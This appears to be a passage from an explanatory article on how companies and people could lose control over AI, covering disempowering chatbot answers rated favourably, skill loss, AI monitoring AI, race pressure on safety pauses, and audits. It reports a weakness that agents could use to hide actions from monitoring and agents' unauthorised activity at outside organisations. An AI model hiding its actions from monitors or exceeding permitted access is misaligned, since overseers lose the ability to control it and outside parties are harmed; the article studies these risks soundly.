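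In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. These cases also became more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025, though the people giving feedback may have changed. The ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train models. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. A company that relied on such scores could unintentionally train its chatbot to encourage deference.

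The study can't show whether society as a whole is losing control. It covers one company's consumer product, one conversation at a time, so it can't follow a person over years or measure what happens to a firm or a government. People may also defer for good reasons, as patients do to doctors. The study's best evidence on whether people use the control they have is the ratings, which suggest that some don't, even when it takes almost no effort.

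### Why stopping gets harder

A firm can lose the ability to withdraw an AI system without deciding to give up that ability, even if the system itself doesn't change. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers who could run its software without AI. A tenth of those remaining leave each year, and the firm trains no replacements because agents do the routine work that beginners used to learn from. After five years, about 59 are left. If the firm needs 50 to run the software by hand, it loses that option in the seventh year.

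Not every lost skill matters in this way. For example, Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowering when someone who has satellite navigation forgets how to navigate by the stars. That seems right for a person choosing a route, but a shipping company that wanted to be able to switch off its satellite receivers would still need some navigators who could use the stars.

AI works so fast that people need AI to check its work, which creates another kind of dependence. OpenAI's monitors examine the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, that it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". A company that relied on AI this much could not switch off all its AI in an emergency without also switching off the AI that protects it. It would have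 to decide which systems to keep running, perhaps with help from those same systems.

A company loses more by waiting when it has rivals. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and said that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Within two weeks Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to build its successors. He had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to investors' demands for fast releases. If Anthropic produced a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of that work for about 12% of the time before the next one, while the wait Amodei recommended would keep it out for between half and three-quarters of that time. Anthropic could still use its older models during the wait, which further reduces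 what it would lose by waiting 14 days.

Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both called for a slower pace in September. Their companies' later releases and short waits are consistent with those calls, since a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to go much slower than its rivals.

### What slows delegation

Audits, liability and distrust, however, all push companies to use the control they have. In October METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The same month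 Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. Auditors can tell a company about a danger it has missed, but these auditors had no power to make it stop.

Even laws that weren't written for AI can make carelessness expensive. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them might claim damages. To sell shares, Anthropic had to tell investors about its risks. The disclosure took about 94 pages and, according to Hindustan Times, included security incidents that the company had not previously disclosed. How much this restrains companies depends on what courts will make them pay. In the example of the two-week pause, the company facing a rival would stop only if it expected to pay for at least £40 billion of the £100 billion in damage.

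Business surveys suggest that most of the economy could still withdraw from AI fairly easily. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026. Large companies are moving faster. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms that have not benefited much so far would lose little by stopping, though neither survey covered whether they would be able to stop.

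Software companies, which have adopted AI especially fast, may show where people still slow work down. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Releases may have grown less because people still have to review and test the code, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or because much of the extra code isn't worth releasing. If review is what limits releases, companies have a reason to give that job to AI.
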